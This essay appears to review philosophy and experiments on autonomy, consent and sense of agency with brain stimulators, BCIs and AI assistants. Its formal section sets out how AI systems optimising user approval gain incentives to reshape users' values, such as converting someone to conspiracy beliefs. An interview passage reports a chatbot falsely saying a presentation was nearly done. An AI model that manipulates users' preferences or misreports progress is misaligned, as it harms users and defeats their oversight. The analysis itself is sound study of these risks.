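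*The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* (Richter, 2026) recounts a case from the philosopher Alfred Mele in which brainwashing leads a good person to do something bad. She acts intentionally, on beliefs and desires that she now has, but we would not hold her morally responsible. *Freedom and Indoctrination* (Garnett) sets out the general argument that a manipulated agent could have the relevant knowledge, respond to reasons, endorse their desires at a higher level and act without coercion. Garnett replies that such agents lack a further kind of freedom, social autonomy, whose absence also explains what is wrong with ordinary indoctrination. Mele's solution depends on how the agent's values arose. Values that someone cannot shed are not their own if they arose by bypassing the person's capacities for controlling their mental life.

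Electrical stimulation bypasses those capacities when it acts, even if the effect is welcome. Bypassing them at that moment cannot be enough to make a new motive foreign to the patient, because then a mood that a stimulator helped to restore could never be the patient's own. As with tracing, it also matters whether the patient made an informed choice to have the treatment. An attention manager bypasses its user's capacities differently, by hiding the messages she would need to think about.

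All these theories allow a person to hold any values, provided the values have the right structure or history. Reath (1998), in *Autonomy, ethical*, describes an alternative in which autonomy requires the capacity to revise one's values in light of objective or fully reasonable ones. We would then ask whether the accountant can still see that a call from her daughter's school matters, or whether the patient can still grieve when there is reason to. This test does not depend on what the changed person approves of, but it lets someone else decide which values are reasonable, which is dangerous if whoever decides can also adjust the device.

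The historical theories have a practical advantage for augmentation systems. A contented user's present desires may look the same whether the user or the system shaped them, but a record of past interventions can show the difference. With that record, the user or someone they trust can consider whether the user would have accepted the process, although the record alone is not enough to decide this.

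### A formal version

Carroll and colleagues state the problem mathematically. Engineers often model an AI system's choices as a Markov decision process, which consists of possible states of the world, available actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward function that scores each step. The system looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximises total expected reward. This standard model keeps the reward function fixed. Carroll and colleagues' "Dynamic Reward" version adds a set of cognitive states, written θ, which cover anything about a person that affects how they evaluate the system's actions. An action can now change both the world and the person:

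T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

This is the probability that action a, taken at time t in world state s with the person in cognitive state θ, leads to a particular new pair of states. Let R(θ; t) be the score that a person in state θ gives to the step taken at time t. Over H steps, three natural objectives are:

- initial valuation: Σ R(θ₀; t), which scores every step by the person's values at the start;
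- final valuation: Σ R(θ_H; t), which scores every step by the person's values at the end;
- real-time valuation: Σ R(θₜ; t), which scores each step by the values the person has at that moment.

Suppose the accountant's attention manager can follow one of two policies for four weeks. Under "Pass", it holds back newsletters and delivers colleagues' messages. Under "Hold", it holds back both, and after the first week the accountant starts to care less about messages and does not change back. We can assign invented point values to each policy. By her initial values, a week of Pass is worth 6 points and a week of Hold is worth 2. By her changed values, a week of Pass is worth 3 and a week of Hold is worth 9.

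| Policy | Initial valuation | Final valuation | Real-time valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 4 × 6 = 24 | 4 × 6 = 24 | 4 × 6 = 24 |
| Hold | 4 × 2 = 8 | 4 × 9 = 36 | 2 + (3 × 9) = 29 |

Pass has the same total under all three valuations because it doesn't change her values. Her initial values favour Pass by a wide margin, while the other two valuations favour Hold. The real-time ranking also depends on how far ahead the system plans. Pass earns 6 points every week. Hold earns 2 in the first week and 9 in each later week, because the first week makes her easier to satisfy. Pass therefore leads over two weeks, by 12 to 11, and Hold leads over three or more.

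Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where only one change in the person's values is possible and it cannot be reversed. If the change makes possible a higher average real-time reward than any available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to cause it. An incentive here means that every optimal policy makes the person's values develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing.

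Neither planning over a shorter period nor favouring the user's initial values solves the problem. A recommender that looks only one step ahead may choose clickbait, which pleases users now but loses their trust later, a loss that longer planning would reveal. A therapy chatbot that learned its goals from a user who endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought might go on encouraging them. Pursuing people's initial values can even drive them away from those values. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but living as one would make him averse to it. An assistant that followed his initial values would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

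These objectives resemble real training methods. Carroll and colleagues liken recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to the real-time objective, because clicks reflect what a user values when clicking. They liken the usual way of training language models on human ratings to the final objective, because raters judge a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. They examine eight objectives in all and find flaws in each.

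| Objective | Whose valuation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Can reward making people easier to please |
| Final | The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Can lock in old values |
| Natural shifts | The one the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their values further |
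| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, with no influence on how values develop | May permit little beyond inaction |
| Myopic | The person's at present, one step ahead | Misses delayed harm and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged | One that somebody has selected as correct | Requires a contestable moral choice |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every one the person could come to have | May permit only inaction |

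The last objective, which Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD, first rules out any policy that some possible version of the user would rate below having no system. From the rest, it selects a policy for which no alternative is better for one version without being worse for another. Suppose a week without the attention manager is worth 4 points by the accountant's initial values and 1 by her changed values. Pass scores higher on both counts. Hold fails because it scores only 2 by her initial values. The criterion can be useful, but it depends on some agreement among the possible versions of a person.

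A person's preferences before and after the change often conflict. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories that would turn him into a believer. Bob now scores being shown them at −100 and being left alone at 10. As a believer, he would score them at 100 and −100. A system maximising his real-time valuation would convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers for a second case, in which a tired woman is scrolling on her couch and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes nudges when tired but wants them once she has energy. Many people who would object to converting Bob would accept the nudge.

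A formula that uses only the numbers must give the same answer in both cases. Drawing on the theories of autonomy, we could also ask whether the person wanted to become someone with these new desires, and whether they could have examined the influence as it worked. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that people in their model cannot explicitly score a change from one set of values to another, which a second-order volition would require. Their examples are also deliberately simple, and adding up scores assumes that an earlier self's satisfaction can be compared with a later self's. The examples still show that "do what the user wants" is an incomplete instruction for a system that can affect what the user wants.

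### Binding a later self

One response is to let people decide in advance. In a Ulysses contract, a person gives an instruction and asks others to follow it even if the person later objects. The name comes from the Greek hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Alice's request that her assistant refuse unhealthy food is such a contract. It protects her from an assistant that would soothe her into giving up her resolution, but it can also bind her after she has changed her mind for good reasons.

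Richter discusses a Dutch case that shows why such contracts matter for brain stimulation. A 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease became manic under stimulation, and medication could not control the mania. His doctors considered him unable to give informed consent while the device was on. Richter quotes the philosopher Walter Glannon on the paradox that the man, by autonomously accepting a treatment, could lose the capacity to decide whether to continue it.

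Richter supports advance written instructions for states such as untreatable mania, like those people prepare in case of an irreversible coma. A patient whose personality changes may treat everyone badly and feel authentic doing so, but still be able to make decisions. Richter argues that removing this patient's implant would intrude too far on their autonomy, even if they had earlier asked for its removal in exactly these circumstances.

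The difference is that the manic patient can no longer weigh reasons properly, while the patient with a changed personality weighs them differently. Mele's brainwashing case shows that new values can have a bad history and leave reasoning intact. This need not count against Richter, because doubts about where someone's values came from do not automatically permit others to operate on that person. The patient may be wrong to regard the new values as their own and still be entitled to refuse surgery.

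How well the earlier person understood the later state also matters. Rainey and colleagues extend the reasoning about drunk drivers to people who knowingly risk a bad change, but early users of a new technology may know too little for that reasoning to apply. If someone writes an instruction knowing equally little about the later state, it has little authority over the person who later has to live with it.

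The stakes are lower for an attention manager, and the user can keep the commitment narrow. If the accountant asks it at nine to hold all routine messages until noon, it can reasonably refuse to release them at eleven, because she knew what the urge to check would feel like and will regain full control within the hour. An instruction to keep discouraging her interest in messages for a year, whatever she says, is much harder to defend. She cannot know what her work or family will require by then, and the system would be changing the person who might want to object. For cases such as Alice's, a reasonable compromise is a waiting period, in which the assistant refuses at first but complies if she repeats the request after a few days. This would protect her from a passing craving, but not from an assistant that uses those days to change her mind.

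### Interventions beyond the original consent

Consent to an adaptive device is also given in advance, and the device may later do things its user did not have in mind. Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference*, imagine a patient, X, with a self-learning stimulator implanted for depression. Her doctors tell her that it will adapt over time and is meant to work on the serotonin system, as her earlier antidepressants did. After several months, the device detects the start of a depressive episode and stimulates her brain's dopamine-based reward circuits instead. The episode passes, but X becomes euphoric and impulsive and has less self-control.

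X agreed to adaptation, but that consent may not cover the new stimulation. Tesink and colleagues compare her to a patient who consents to the removal of an ovarian cyst. If the surgeon notices another problem that is not life-threatening and performs a second procedure without asking, the first consent does not cover it. If X's consent covered anything the algorithm might select, the device would have a freedom that medical ethics does not give surgeons. On this view, the new stimulation could infringe her mental rights, a group of proposed moral and legal rights that protect the mind from interference. The case is hypothetical, and today's threshold-based stimulators for Parkinson's disease could not make such a switch.

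It is unclear who, if anyone, has infringed X's rights. Tesink and colleagues doubt that it is the designer, whose control over a self-learning algorithm shrinks as the algorithm takes in new data, or the doctor, who did not select the stimulation and may learn of it only afterwards. The doctor can switch the device off, but that does not make the doctor the infringer, just as a nurse who could stop an unauthorised operation is not the one performing it. The remaining candidate is the device, which can infringe rights only if it is a moral agent.

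On demanding accounts, a moral agent must be capable of moral reasoning, which usually means being conscious and rational, and AI systems may not qualify. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders require only that a system be autonomous, interactive and adaptive and that its actions have moral consequences. Tesink and colleagues assume a similarly minimal account, which they acknowledge is contested. They add that a device could infringe a right without being blameworthy.

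Much of the argument depends on this assumption, and one of the paper's own examples counts against it. Tesink and colleagues say that a cat that makes someone delirious by contaminating a water tank infringes nobody's rights, because it is not a moral agent. Yet a cat acts without outside control, interacts with its surroundings and adapts to them, and its actions can have serious consequences for people. If these features do not make the cat capable of infringing rights, it is unclear why they should make a stimulator capable of it.

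Even if the device is a moral agent, it must also be separate from X, because people ordinarily hold rights against others. Tesink and colleagues compare three possibilities:

- **Two agents:** the device acts on X as another person might, and stimulation beyond her consent can infringe her rights.
- **One agent:** the device has become part of X's own agency, so the euphoria is no more an infringement than an unwanted memory.
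- **A hybrid agent:** X and the device sometimes act together and sometimes separately, and an infringement is possible only when they act separately.

The choice of description also affects the doctor's responsibility. If the device is infringing X's rights, a doctor who knowingly lets it continue may be complicit in a wrong. If X and the device are one agent, there is no separate wrongdoer to be complicit with, though the doctor could still be negligent. Tesink and colleagues do not settle which description is right, but they warn that protection based only on rights may be too weak or too strong when it is unclear how many agents there are.

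The one-agent view implies that the more deeply a device shapes its user's motives, the stronger the case for calling it part of the user, and the less protection the user has against it. The theories of autonomy give a reason to resist this conclusion. A process can contribute to everything someone does and still be foreign to them, as Frankfurt's unwilling addict shows. X never agreed to stimulation of her reward circuits, and the stimulation weakens the self-control she would need to take ownership of it.

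A simpler explanation may be that people wronged X before the device acted. They told her the stimulator would work on one brain system, then gave her a device that could switch to another, exposing her to an intervention she had not accepted. This explanation does not require the device to be a moral agent, and it fits Richter's view that devices cannot be responsible and that patients, clinicians, researchers and developers remain so.

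Consent could then specify what an adaptive device may change. Tesink and colleagues note that valid consent usually authorises particular interventions within constraints. They object to making a device wait for a doctor's approval, because the delay could cause harm at the start of a seizure or an acute episode. But a fixed limit on which circuits the device may stimulate need not cause delay. X's device could have continued the treatment she had accepted while her doctors asked about a new one. They would still have to decide when to ask, and Richter reports that it is unclear whether clinicians should seek consent with stimulation on or off. If a patient's illness and treatment both affect her judgment, her decision will be influenced either way.

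### What a patient can delegate

Richter argues that autonomy is more basic than agency, the capacity to make choices and carry them out. Earlier researchers had treated agency as more basic. On Richter's account, rust forms and sugar dissolves without anybody acting, and a person's movement is an action only if they can take a stance on it as their own. He draws on reports from patients with deep brain stimulation who said they felt like a robot or an electric doll. To complain in this way, patients must still be able to distance themselves from what the device is doing, so the most troubling change may be one they don't complain about.

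He distinguishes three levels of autonomy:

| Level | What it involves | Whether a device can take it over |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | Selecting means to a given end | Almost completely, within limits |
| Strategic | Selecting or ranking ends within a general goal | Partly, if people can intervene |
| Moral | Recognising a principle as one's own reason for acting | No |

Richter considers delegation at the operational and strategic levels acceptable if it preserves or increases the patient's autonomy. For strategic delegation, patients must be able to understand, assess, challenge and interrupt what the device does. Speech software that helps a paralysed person select letters easily meets the standard, because the person still decides what to say.

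A stimulator for depression is a harder case. Richter discusses the example of a woman who has to attend a funeral while her device automatically adjusts her mood. The device measures her brain activity but has no information about the funeral, so it may treat appropriate sadness as a symptom. Doctors cannot give it a simple rule, because clinical depression and ordinary sadness are hard to tell apart even in brain recordings. Richter suggests asking her before each stimulation but recognises that this would be impractical several times a day. It would also make her responsible for understanding how the device behaves in different situations.

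These conditions for delegation can usefully guide design, but they do not show whether a patient's new values are her own. Richter says that the brainwashed person in Mele's case acts autonomously at the operational and strategic levels, so the loss of autonomy appears only at the moral level, for which he offers no observable criterion. Being able to interrupt a device protects a patient only if she still sees a reason to interrupt it. A woman who feels cheerful at a funeral may not want to switch her device off, even if she can. If she can foresee such an occasion, she could decide beforehand, with her doctor, to have the device reduce stimulation that day.

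## The feeling of control and actual control

Patients who say that a stimulator makes them feel like a robot are describing a weakened sense of agency, the feeling of causing and controlling one's actions and their effects. Their complaints are a useful warning. A lack of complaints is less informative, because experiments with BCIs, robots and computers show that people can feel in control when they are not. The experiments also show that people can sometimes judge their control quite well.

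### What the sense of agency is

A sense of agency is different from causal influence. *Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026) analyses forcing, a technique in which a magician steers a spectator towards a particular card while the spectator feels that they chose freely. The feeling is sincere, but it is not evidence that the choice was uninfluenced. Toida adds that outside influence alone does not remove agency, because the order and layout of options affect almost every choice people make.

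The feeling of control also differs from responsibility. *From Freedom From to Freedom To* gives the example of a man in a firing squad in which, by convention, one rifle holds a blank. He may doubt that his bullet hit the prisoner, but he knows whether he pulled the trigger. His sense of agency over firing doesn't determine how much blame he deserves for the death.

In this research, ownership is the feeling that a body part is one's own. If a doctor lifts a patient's arm, the patient feels that the arm is theirs but not that they are moving it.

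Toida distinguishes between agency over decisions, actions and outcomes. Someone told which object to pick up may feel full control over the movement but none over the choice. If they choose the object and software corrects the path of their virtual hand, the choice still feels like theirs, but the movement feels less so. Answers to a general question such as "Did you feel in control?" may not reveal these differences.

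Psychologists have two main explanations of how the feeling of control arises. According to the comparator model, the brain predicts what a movement will look and feel like, and the feeling weakens when what happens doesn't match the prediction. The second explanation is that people infer afterwards whether they caused a result, based on whether it fits what they intended and whether they can see another cause. Many researchers now think the brain combines both kinds of evidence. Brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) are useful for studying this because their users get no sensation of movement from their muscles and have to rely more on what they see.

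### Ratings and intentional binding

Researchers distinguish the feeling of agency, which accompanies an action without reflection, from the judgement of agency, which a person makes when they think about what they did. They measure the judgement by asking people to rate their control or answer yes-or-no questions about it. These answers are easy to collect, but *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* warns that participants may give the answers they think the experimenter expects.

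To measure the feeling without asking about it, many researchers use intentional binding, the perceived shortening of time between an action and its effect. In a typical experiment, a participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later and estimates the delay. The experimenter compares this with a passive condition, such as one in which someone else pushes the participant's finger onto the key:

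binding = estimated delay after a passive movement − estimated delay after a voluntary movement

If the average estimates are 420 and 380 milliseconds, binding is 40 milliseconds. According to *Beyond the “urge to move”*, the traditional evidence linking this effect to agency is that it disappears when the movement is passive or caused by a magnetic pulse to the brain.

Newer evidence casts doubt on the link between temporal binding and the sense of agency. Kong, Vernet and Farnè (2026), in *The sense of agency in near and far space*, reanalysed an experiment in which people lit a virtual bulb by pressing a key, had an experimenter press their finger down, or watched the bulb light up. Participants' time estimates were similar for voluntary and passive presses, and shorter for both than for watching. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* also reports binding without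 intended actions and attributes some of the earlier results to faulty methods. Binding may therefore show that people perceive two events as cause and effect, regardless of who acted. *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* found no significant correlation between binding and questionnaire scores for agency in patients or in the comparison group. Binding is thus weak evidence of how much control people feel, and neither binding nor ratings measure how much control they have.

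### BCIs with altered feedback

In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015) disrupted the usual connection between what BCI users do and what they see. Fifteen healthy people learned to move a cursor left or right by imagining clasping the left or right hand, while a decoder read their brain waves through the scalp. On each trial, an arrow showed which way to aim. The researchers then delayed the cursor by up to 3.75 seconds or moved it at random, without using the brain signals. For eight participants, they also reversed its direction on some trials. After each trial, participants said whether they had felt in control of the cursor.

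In the first of two experiments, participants answered yes on 84% of trials when the cursor responded immediately and on 58% when it responded after the longest delay. With a reversed cursor, the figure was 20% to 34%. With the random cursor, it averaged 39% across both experiments and varied widely between people. The decoder identified the intended direction about equally well in every condition, so the differences were not caused by participants giving up.

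The answers were best predicted by how often the cursor moved in the right direction. In the first experiment, participants became as likely to answer yes as no when the cursor moved the right way about 62% to 68% of the time, whether it followed their brain signals, lagged behind them or reversed them. For the random cursor, the figure was 65%. Once Evans and colleagues accounted for the cursor's movement, the decoder's accuracy explained only 0.07% of the remaining variation. Someone whose brain signals pointed the wrong way could feel in control if the reversal sent the cursor the right way.

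Despite these results, the feeling of control is still some evidence of actual control. Participants felt in control far more often when they actually were, because real influence usually made the cursor go where they wanted. The feeling becomes misleading when something other than the user's influence produces the success. This is a particular concern with BCI copilots, which are AI systems that help complete a user's movements.

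The sample was small, and scalp recordings are slow and noisy. Participants in the second experiment were insensitive to delays under a second, although delays of 150 to 300 milliseconds can disturb the sense of agency over ordinary movements. Perhaps they relied on the screen because they had so little other information. *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* draws on experiments with a man with tetraplegia whose brain implant controlled electrical stimulation of his hand muscles. Activity in his motor cortex varied with whether the feedback matched his intended movement and with his ratings of agency. Feedback may therefore matter to skilled users of implants too, though this evidence comes from one person.

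Bashford and Mehring (2016), in *Ownership and Agency of an Independent Supernumerary Hand*, led people to believe that they were controlling an extra virtual hand with their brains. The hand made the correct movement 80% of the time, but brain activity had no effect on it. *Mine Works Better* reviews several such studies and reports that people experienced agency without any actual control. In one study it describes, participants rated their agency at 3.1 out of 7 when a robotic avatar responded correctly 80% of the time, and at 4.6 when the experimenters added false successes to bring the rate to 90%. Making users feel more in control can also reduce the control they have. In another study it describes, flattering feedback helped people who were poor at controlling a brain-computer interface, but people who had been good at it performed worse.

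The effect isn't limited to BCIs. In *Modified sensory feedback enhances the sense of agency during continuous body movements*, people in virtual reality traced a path with a hand they could not see. A ball appeared to mark the hand's position but was actually halfway between the hand and where the hand should have been. People felt more agency with this corrected display, even though it represented their movements less accurately.

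People can also judge their control of a BCI fairly well. In *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency*, Caspar, De Beir and colleagues (2021) recruited 30 people for each of two studies and taught them to make a robotic hand press a key by imagining a hand movement. The researchers gave no false feedback and didn't tell participants how accurately the decoder had read their brain activity during training. Participants with higher decoding accuracy still reported more control. The published coefficients imply that accuracy explained about 19% of the variation in felt control in the first study and 9% in the second. In the second study, average accuracy rose from 59.5% to 61.7% between two days of training, but felt control didn't change significantly.

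Caspar and colleagues suggest that agency over a BCI may not be an illusion. Their result is compatible with the experiment by Evans and colleagues, because a better decoder also makes the hand move more often when the user wants it to. Participants could have judged their control correctly just by watching the hand. Caspar and colleagues also found no overall difference in estimated delays between the robotic hand and the participant's own hand, but this average combined opposite differences at short and long delays. They acknowledge that they needed a passive condition to establish how much agency participants felt.

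### Machines that assist or follow instructions

In shared autonomy, a user and an AI system both contribute to the same movement or output. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people guide a robot arm towards a small can with a joystick. Software calculated the straight path to the can and combined its own command with the user's:

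output = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × user's command

The user steered alone at α = 0, while at α = 1 the software set the direction, although the arm moved only while the user pushed the joystick. Each participant tried five levels of α without knowing which was active, then rated statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm."

As α increased, the arm took shorter paths and participants felt less in control. Across all trials, longer paths went with higher agency ratings (r = 0.52). The cursor experiments might suggest the opposite, since the arm was performing better. The results likely differ because people using a joystick can feel what they are commanding and notice when the arm does something else.

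Collier and colleagues measured this mismatch as the angle between the user's command and the arm's movement. If a user pushes forward while the software steers left with an equally strong command, the arm moves 45 degrees away from the user's command at α = 0.5 and about 72 degrees away at α = 0.75. Agency ratings were lower when the angle was larger, so Collier and colleagues propose that assistive robots could monitor the angle to estimate one part of the user's sense of agency in real time.

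However, the angle measures disagreement, not a lack of influence. If the user also wants to go left, the angle is zero at every level of α. At α = 1, the user would then see perfect agreement, even though pushing the joystick another way would not change the arm's direction. A robot that predicted its user well could take over almost completely while the angle stayed near zero.

Raising α both improved performance and reduced the user's influence, so the experiment cannot separate their effects on the ratings. Collier and colleagues did not recruit people with disabilities and warn against applying the results directly to this group. They also cite studies in which more automation increased the sense of agency. When participants could set α themselves, they averaged close to 0.5 in just over half the trials, but the dial started at 0.5 and many never moved it.

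When a person instructs a computer to act, the computer carries out the whole action. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) reports two online experiments on this, with 36 and 50 people. In the second, participants pressed a key, a synthetic voice said "left" or "right", and a game character moved that way to win or lose points. The arrow keys let participants choose the direction, while the spacebar made the computer choose at random. The first experiment was similar but had a beep before the voice and no points.

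In both experiments, participants underestimated the delay after their own key press but not the delay before the final movement. Didion and colleagues conclude that people feel agency over a computer's first response to an instruction but not over the final outcome. They collected explicit ratings only in the second experiment, and these showed a different pattern. Participants mostly said that they had caused the character's movement when they had chosen its direction, and mostly said that they had not when the computer had chosen it, even if the move won points.

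The ratings are more convincing than the time estimates. Didion and colleagues had no passive condition and tested for binding by comparing errors in the estimates with zero. Kong and colleagues reject that method because people misjudge short delays for many reasons unrelated to agency. Didion and colleagues also used a regression to remove the effect of each delay's actual length. The remaining errors average about zero across the experiment, so if people seem to underestimate one interval, they must seem to overestimate another. Didion and colleagues report a similar pattern in the raw errors from the first experiment, but those errors would still need to be compared with a baseline.

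Participants in the cursor experiment often claimed control of random movements, while those in the game denied having control even when they won. This is probably because the game players knew the spacebar could not select a direction, while nobody using the cursor could tell from its movement alone when it was random. Understanding how a system works may help people judge their influence over it more accurately.

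### What users say about their own control

Laboratory ratings usually concern a single movement, but interviews can show how a system affects someone's life. *Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert, Cook and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with six of the fifteen people who had received an experimental implant that predicted epileptic seizures. The implant sent warnings to a handheld device, and the patient decided whether to take medication, find a safe place or do nothing.

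Four patients said the implant gave them more confidence or control. One of them felt it had become part of her and said, "with this device I found myself". Another patient ignored the warnings. The sixth had never thought of herself as epileptic, and the device was "always beeping and always red". She felt she had no control over what she would do, and she became depressed.

Gilbert and colleagues use the term "self-estrangement" for welcome changes as well as distressing ones. They suggest that the patient who found herself through the device may have had a distorted view of her abilities, since she also said nothing could stop her. They acknowledge that it is impossible to tell from patients' accounts alone whether those accounts are accurate. A log of each person's warnings and seizures would help show whether the confident patients had good reason to feel safer, and whether the distressed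 patient received accurate warnings or false alarms.

Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) reported more uniformly positive results in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*. They studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through video diaries and interviews at home or at work. Several of the researchers were at Google, which funded the study. They use "agency" to mean a general sense of being able to shape one's life, as distinct from the sense of agency over particular actions. Participants most often said that chatbots had increased this general sense of agency. One credited chatbots with her rising pay, and another with helping her leave an unfaithful partner.

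These perceived gains often mattered more to participants than the chatbots' mistakes. A business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors, and it repeatedly told her that the work was nearly finished. Ten hours before the meeting, she found that it had failed, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using chatbots because she believed they had taken her from 60% of her potential to more than 80%. But some participants reported no gain in agency, and one who doubted her own abilities got stuck revising emails because she assumed the chatbot's writing was better than hers.

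The contrast between the two interview studies may come partly from how people joined them. Beacock and colleagues recruited people who already used chatbots every day, so anyone who had tried one, disliked it and stopped was unlikely to take part. The epilepsy trial included people who had agreed to an implant before they knew what living with it would be like.

Interviews are good evidence of what people experience, why they keep using a system and what they want from it, including whether patients wish to adjust their own stimulation. Some of these experiences matter regardless of how much control the user actually has. The epilepsy patient's depression, for example, was a harm even if every warning was correct. But interviews cannot show that a user's decisions have improved, especially as AI advice can inflate people's confidence. Beacock and colleagues accept that some of the gains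 may be illusory and that their method cannot establish causes. To know whether the chatbot raised a woman's pay, we would need to know what she would have earned without it. Randomly giving some people access could show the chatbot's average effect on pay across a group, but not its effect on her pay.

### Varying influence and success separately

None of these experiments fully separated a user's influence from the system's success. A random cursor also missed more often than one that followed the user's commands, so Evans and colleagues could separate the two only in their analysis. Didion and colleagues had some cases where the spacebar produced success without influence, but they could not examine influence without success because almost no participants used the arrow keys to lose points.

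A cursor experiment could vary the two independently. The experimenter sets the target, so the computer can move towards it without reading the user's intentions. Let w be the share of moves that the user's brain signals control, d the decoder's accuracy, and q the share of the computer's own moves that go the right way. Then

success = (w × d) + ((1 − w) × q)

Suppose the decoder is right 75% of the time. By choosing q, the experimenter can produce the same rate of success with very different amounts of user influence:

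| Moves the user controls | Computer's accuracy needed for 65% success | Computer's accuracy needed for 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25% | 100% |
| 20% | 62.5% | 81.25% |

Participants would try all four combinations of success rate and share of the moves without knowing which was active. If their ratings of control changed with the success rate but not with their share of the moves, the feeling of control would be a poor guide to actual influence. If they gave higher ratings when they controlled more of the moves at the same success rate, they would be detecting something about their influence.

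The questions should cover the decision, the movement and the outcome separately, and any measure of binding would need a passive condition. Repeating the test after explaining the system to participants would show whether understanding improves their judgement. The experiment should also run for weeks and include people who depend on such devices, because experienced users may notice things that beginners miss. Participants should sometimes choose a new target that is not given to the computer. If the cursor has been reaching the right place without the user's help, it will keep heading for the old target.

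## Who controls speech and movement that AI completes

A computer can steer a cursor to the right place while the user still feels in control of the movement. Speech BCIs can do something similar with words, because a language model helps choose them. A sentence may therefore come out right partly because it was statistically likely.

### How a language prior completes a word

In the speech BCI that a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis used at home, the decoder estimates the probability of each English phoneme, or unit of speech sound, every 80 milliseconds. As *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* explains, a language model then finds the most likely sequence of words from a vocabulary of more than 125,000. The model supplies a language prior, an estimate of how likely each word is before the brain signal is taken into account. Bayes' rule combines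 the prior with the signal:

P(word | signal) ∝ P(signal | word) × P(word)

The first term on the right measures how well the signal fits a word, and the second is the word's prior probability. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the system calculates the product for every candidate word and divides each one by the sum of all the products.

Suppose a nurse asks a patient whether she is ready for a procedure, and the patient tries to say "I am not ready." The decoder has narrowed the third word to "not" or "now". The signal fits "not" better, by 0.6 to 0.4, but the prior favours "now" by 0.9 to 0.1. These numbers are invented, but the calculation is standard.

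| Word | Fit with the signal | Prior | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.42 ≈ 0.14 |
| now | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.36 / 0.42 ≈ 0.86 |

The system outputs "I am now ready" and gives "now" a probability of about 0.86. The patient's signal would have had to favour "not" by more than 9 to 1 for that word to appear on the screen.

Real systems compare whole sequences of words, and their designers can change how much the prior counts. One way is to raise it to a power λ:

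score = P(signal | word) × P(word)^λ

With λ = 0 the system ignores the prior, and with λ = 1 it follows Bayes' rule. In this example the system chooses "not" only if λ is below about 0.18. The best setting depends on the quality of the signal. In *Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG*, Maghsoudi and Kankanala (2026) decoded words from the magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the head. Imagined speech gives a weaker signal than heard speech. For imagined speech, the best balance shifted towards the language model, and the language model improved the results more. A prior therefore helps most when the user's own signal has the least influence on the words.

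The patient's example also shows why designers accept this. Suppose users in her position mean "now" 90% of the time, as the prior predicts, and the signal points to the right word 60% of the time. Adding the prior makes the system always output "now", because "now" remains more likely even when the signal points to "not". This raises the system's accuracy from 60% to 90%, but users can no longer say "not". The system therefore fails the tracking condition for this word, since its output would be the same whichever word the user wanted.

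Real signals vary in strength, so a user could sometimes get "not" through. The danger is greatest for words that are rare but important. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a review, lists negation, personal names and unusual expressions as cases where an interface has to keep an unlikely choice available. It also describes systems that use the preceding question to narrow the likely answers. This should help with ordinary answers, but it could make an unexpected answer even harder to give.

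### What fluent output can hide

Without a language model, a doubtful signal tends to produce a garbled string of sounds, which at least shows that something has gone wrong. With one, the same signal can produce "I am now ready", which looks as good as a correct sentence. Displaying the probability would not help much, because a weak signal with a strong prior can give the same 0.86 as a clear signal with a neutral prior. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026) warns that language models can mask weak signals and pull the output towards common phrases, and recommends that tests of speech BCIs separate the contribution of the brain signal from that of the language model.

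The usual measure of accuracy does not make this separation:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words the user intended

If a patient tries to say "I am not ready" and the system produces "I am now ready," one word out of four is wrong, so the error rate is 25%. "I am not prepared" would have the same error rate, although it means what the patient wanted to say.

By this measure, speech BCIs have improved quickly. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (2023) reported a word error rate of 23.8% with a 125,000-word vocabulary. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* reports that a later implant reached 97.5% word accuracy over more than eight months with a vocabulary of the same size. Larger language models have brought further gains. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026)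 reports that, on recordings from one participant, a system built around an audio-language model reached an error rate of 10.22% when it combined several models, compared with 24.69% for the previous system of its type. These overall rates do not show whether users became better able to say unlikely things, so a test on sentences to which the language model assigns a low probability would be more informative.

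A user who can check the text has some protection. The home system displays each word as it decodes it, and the user can make corrections with his gaze or a brain-controlled cursor. A synthetic voice, modelled on his voice before his illness, can then read the finished sentence aloud. He would probably notice a mistaken "now" before anyone heard it, though correcting it takes time. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* therefore proposes judging assistance by how much correction it saves while preserving the distinctions the user intended.

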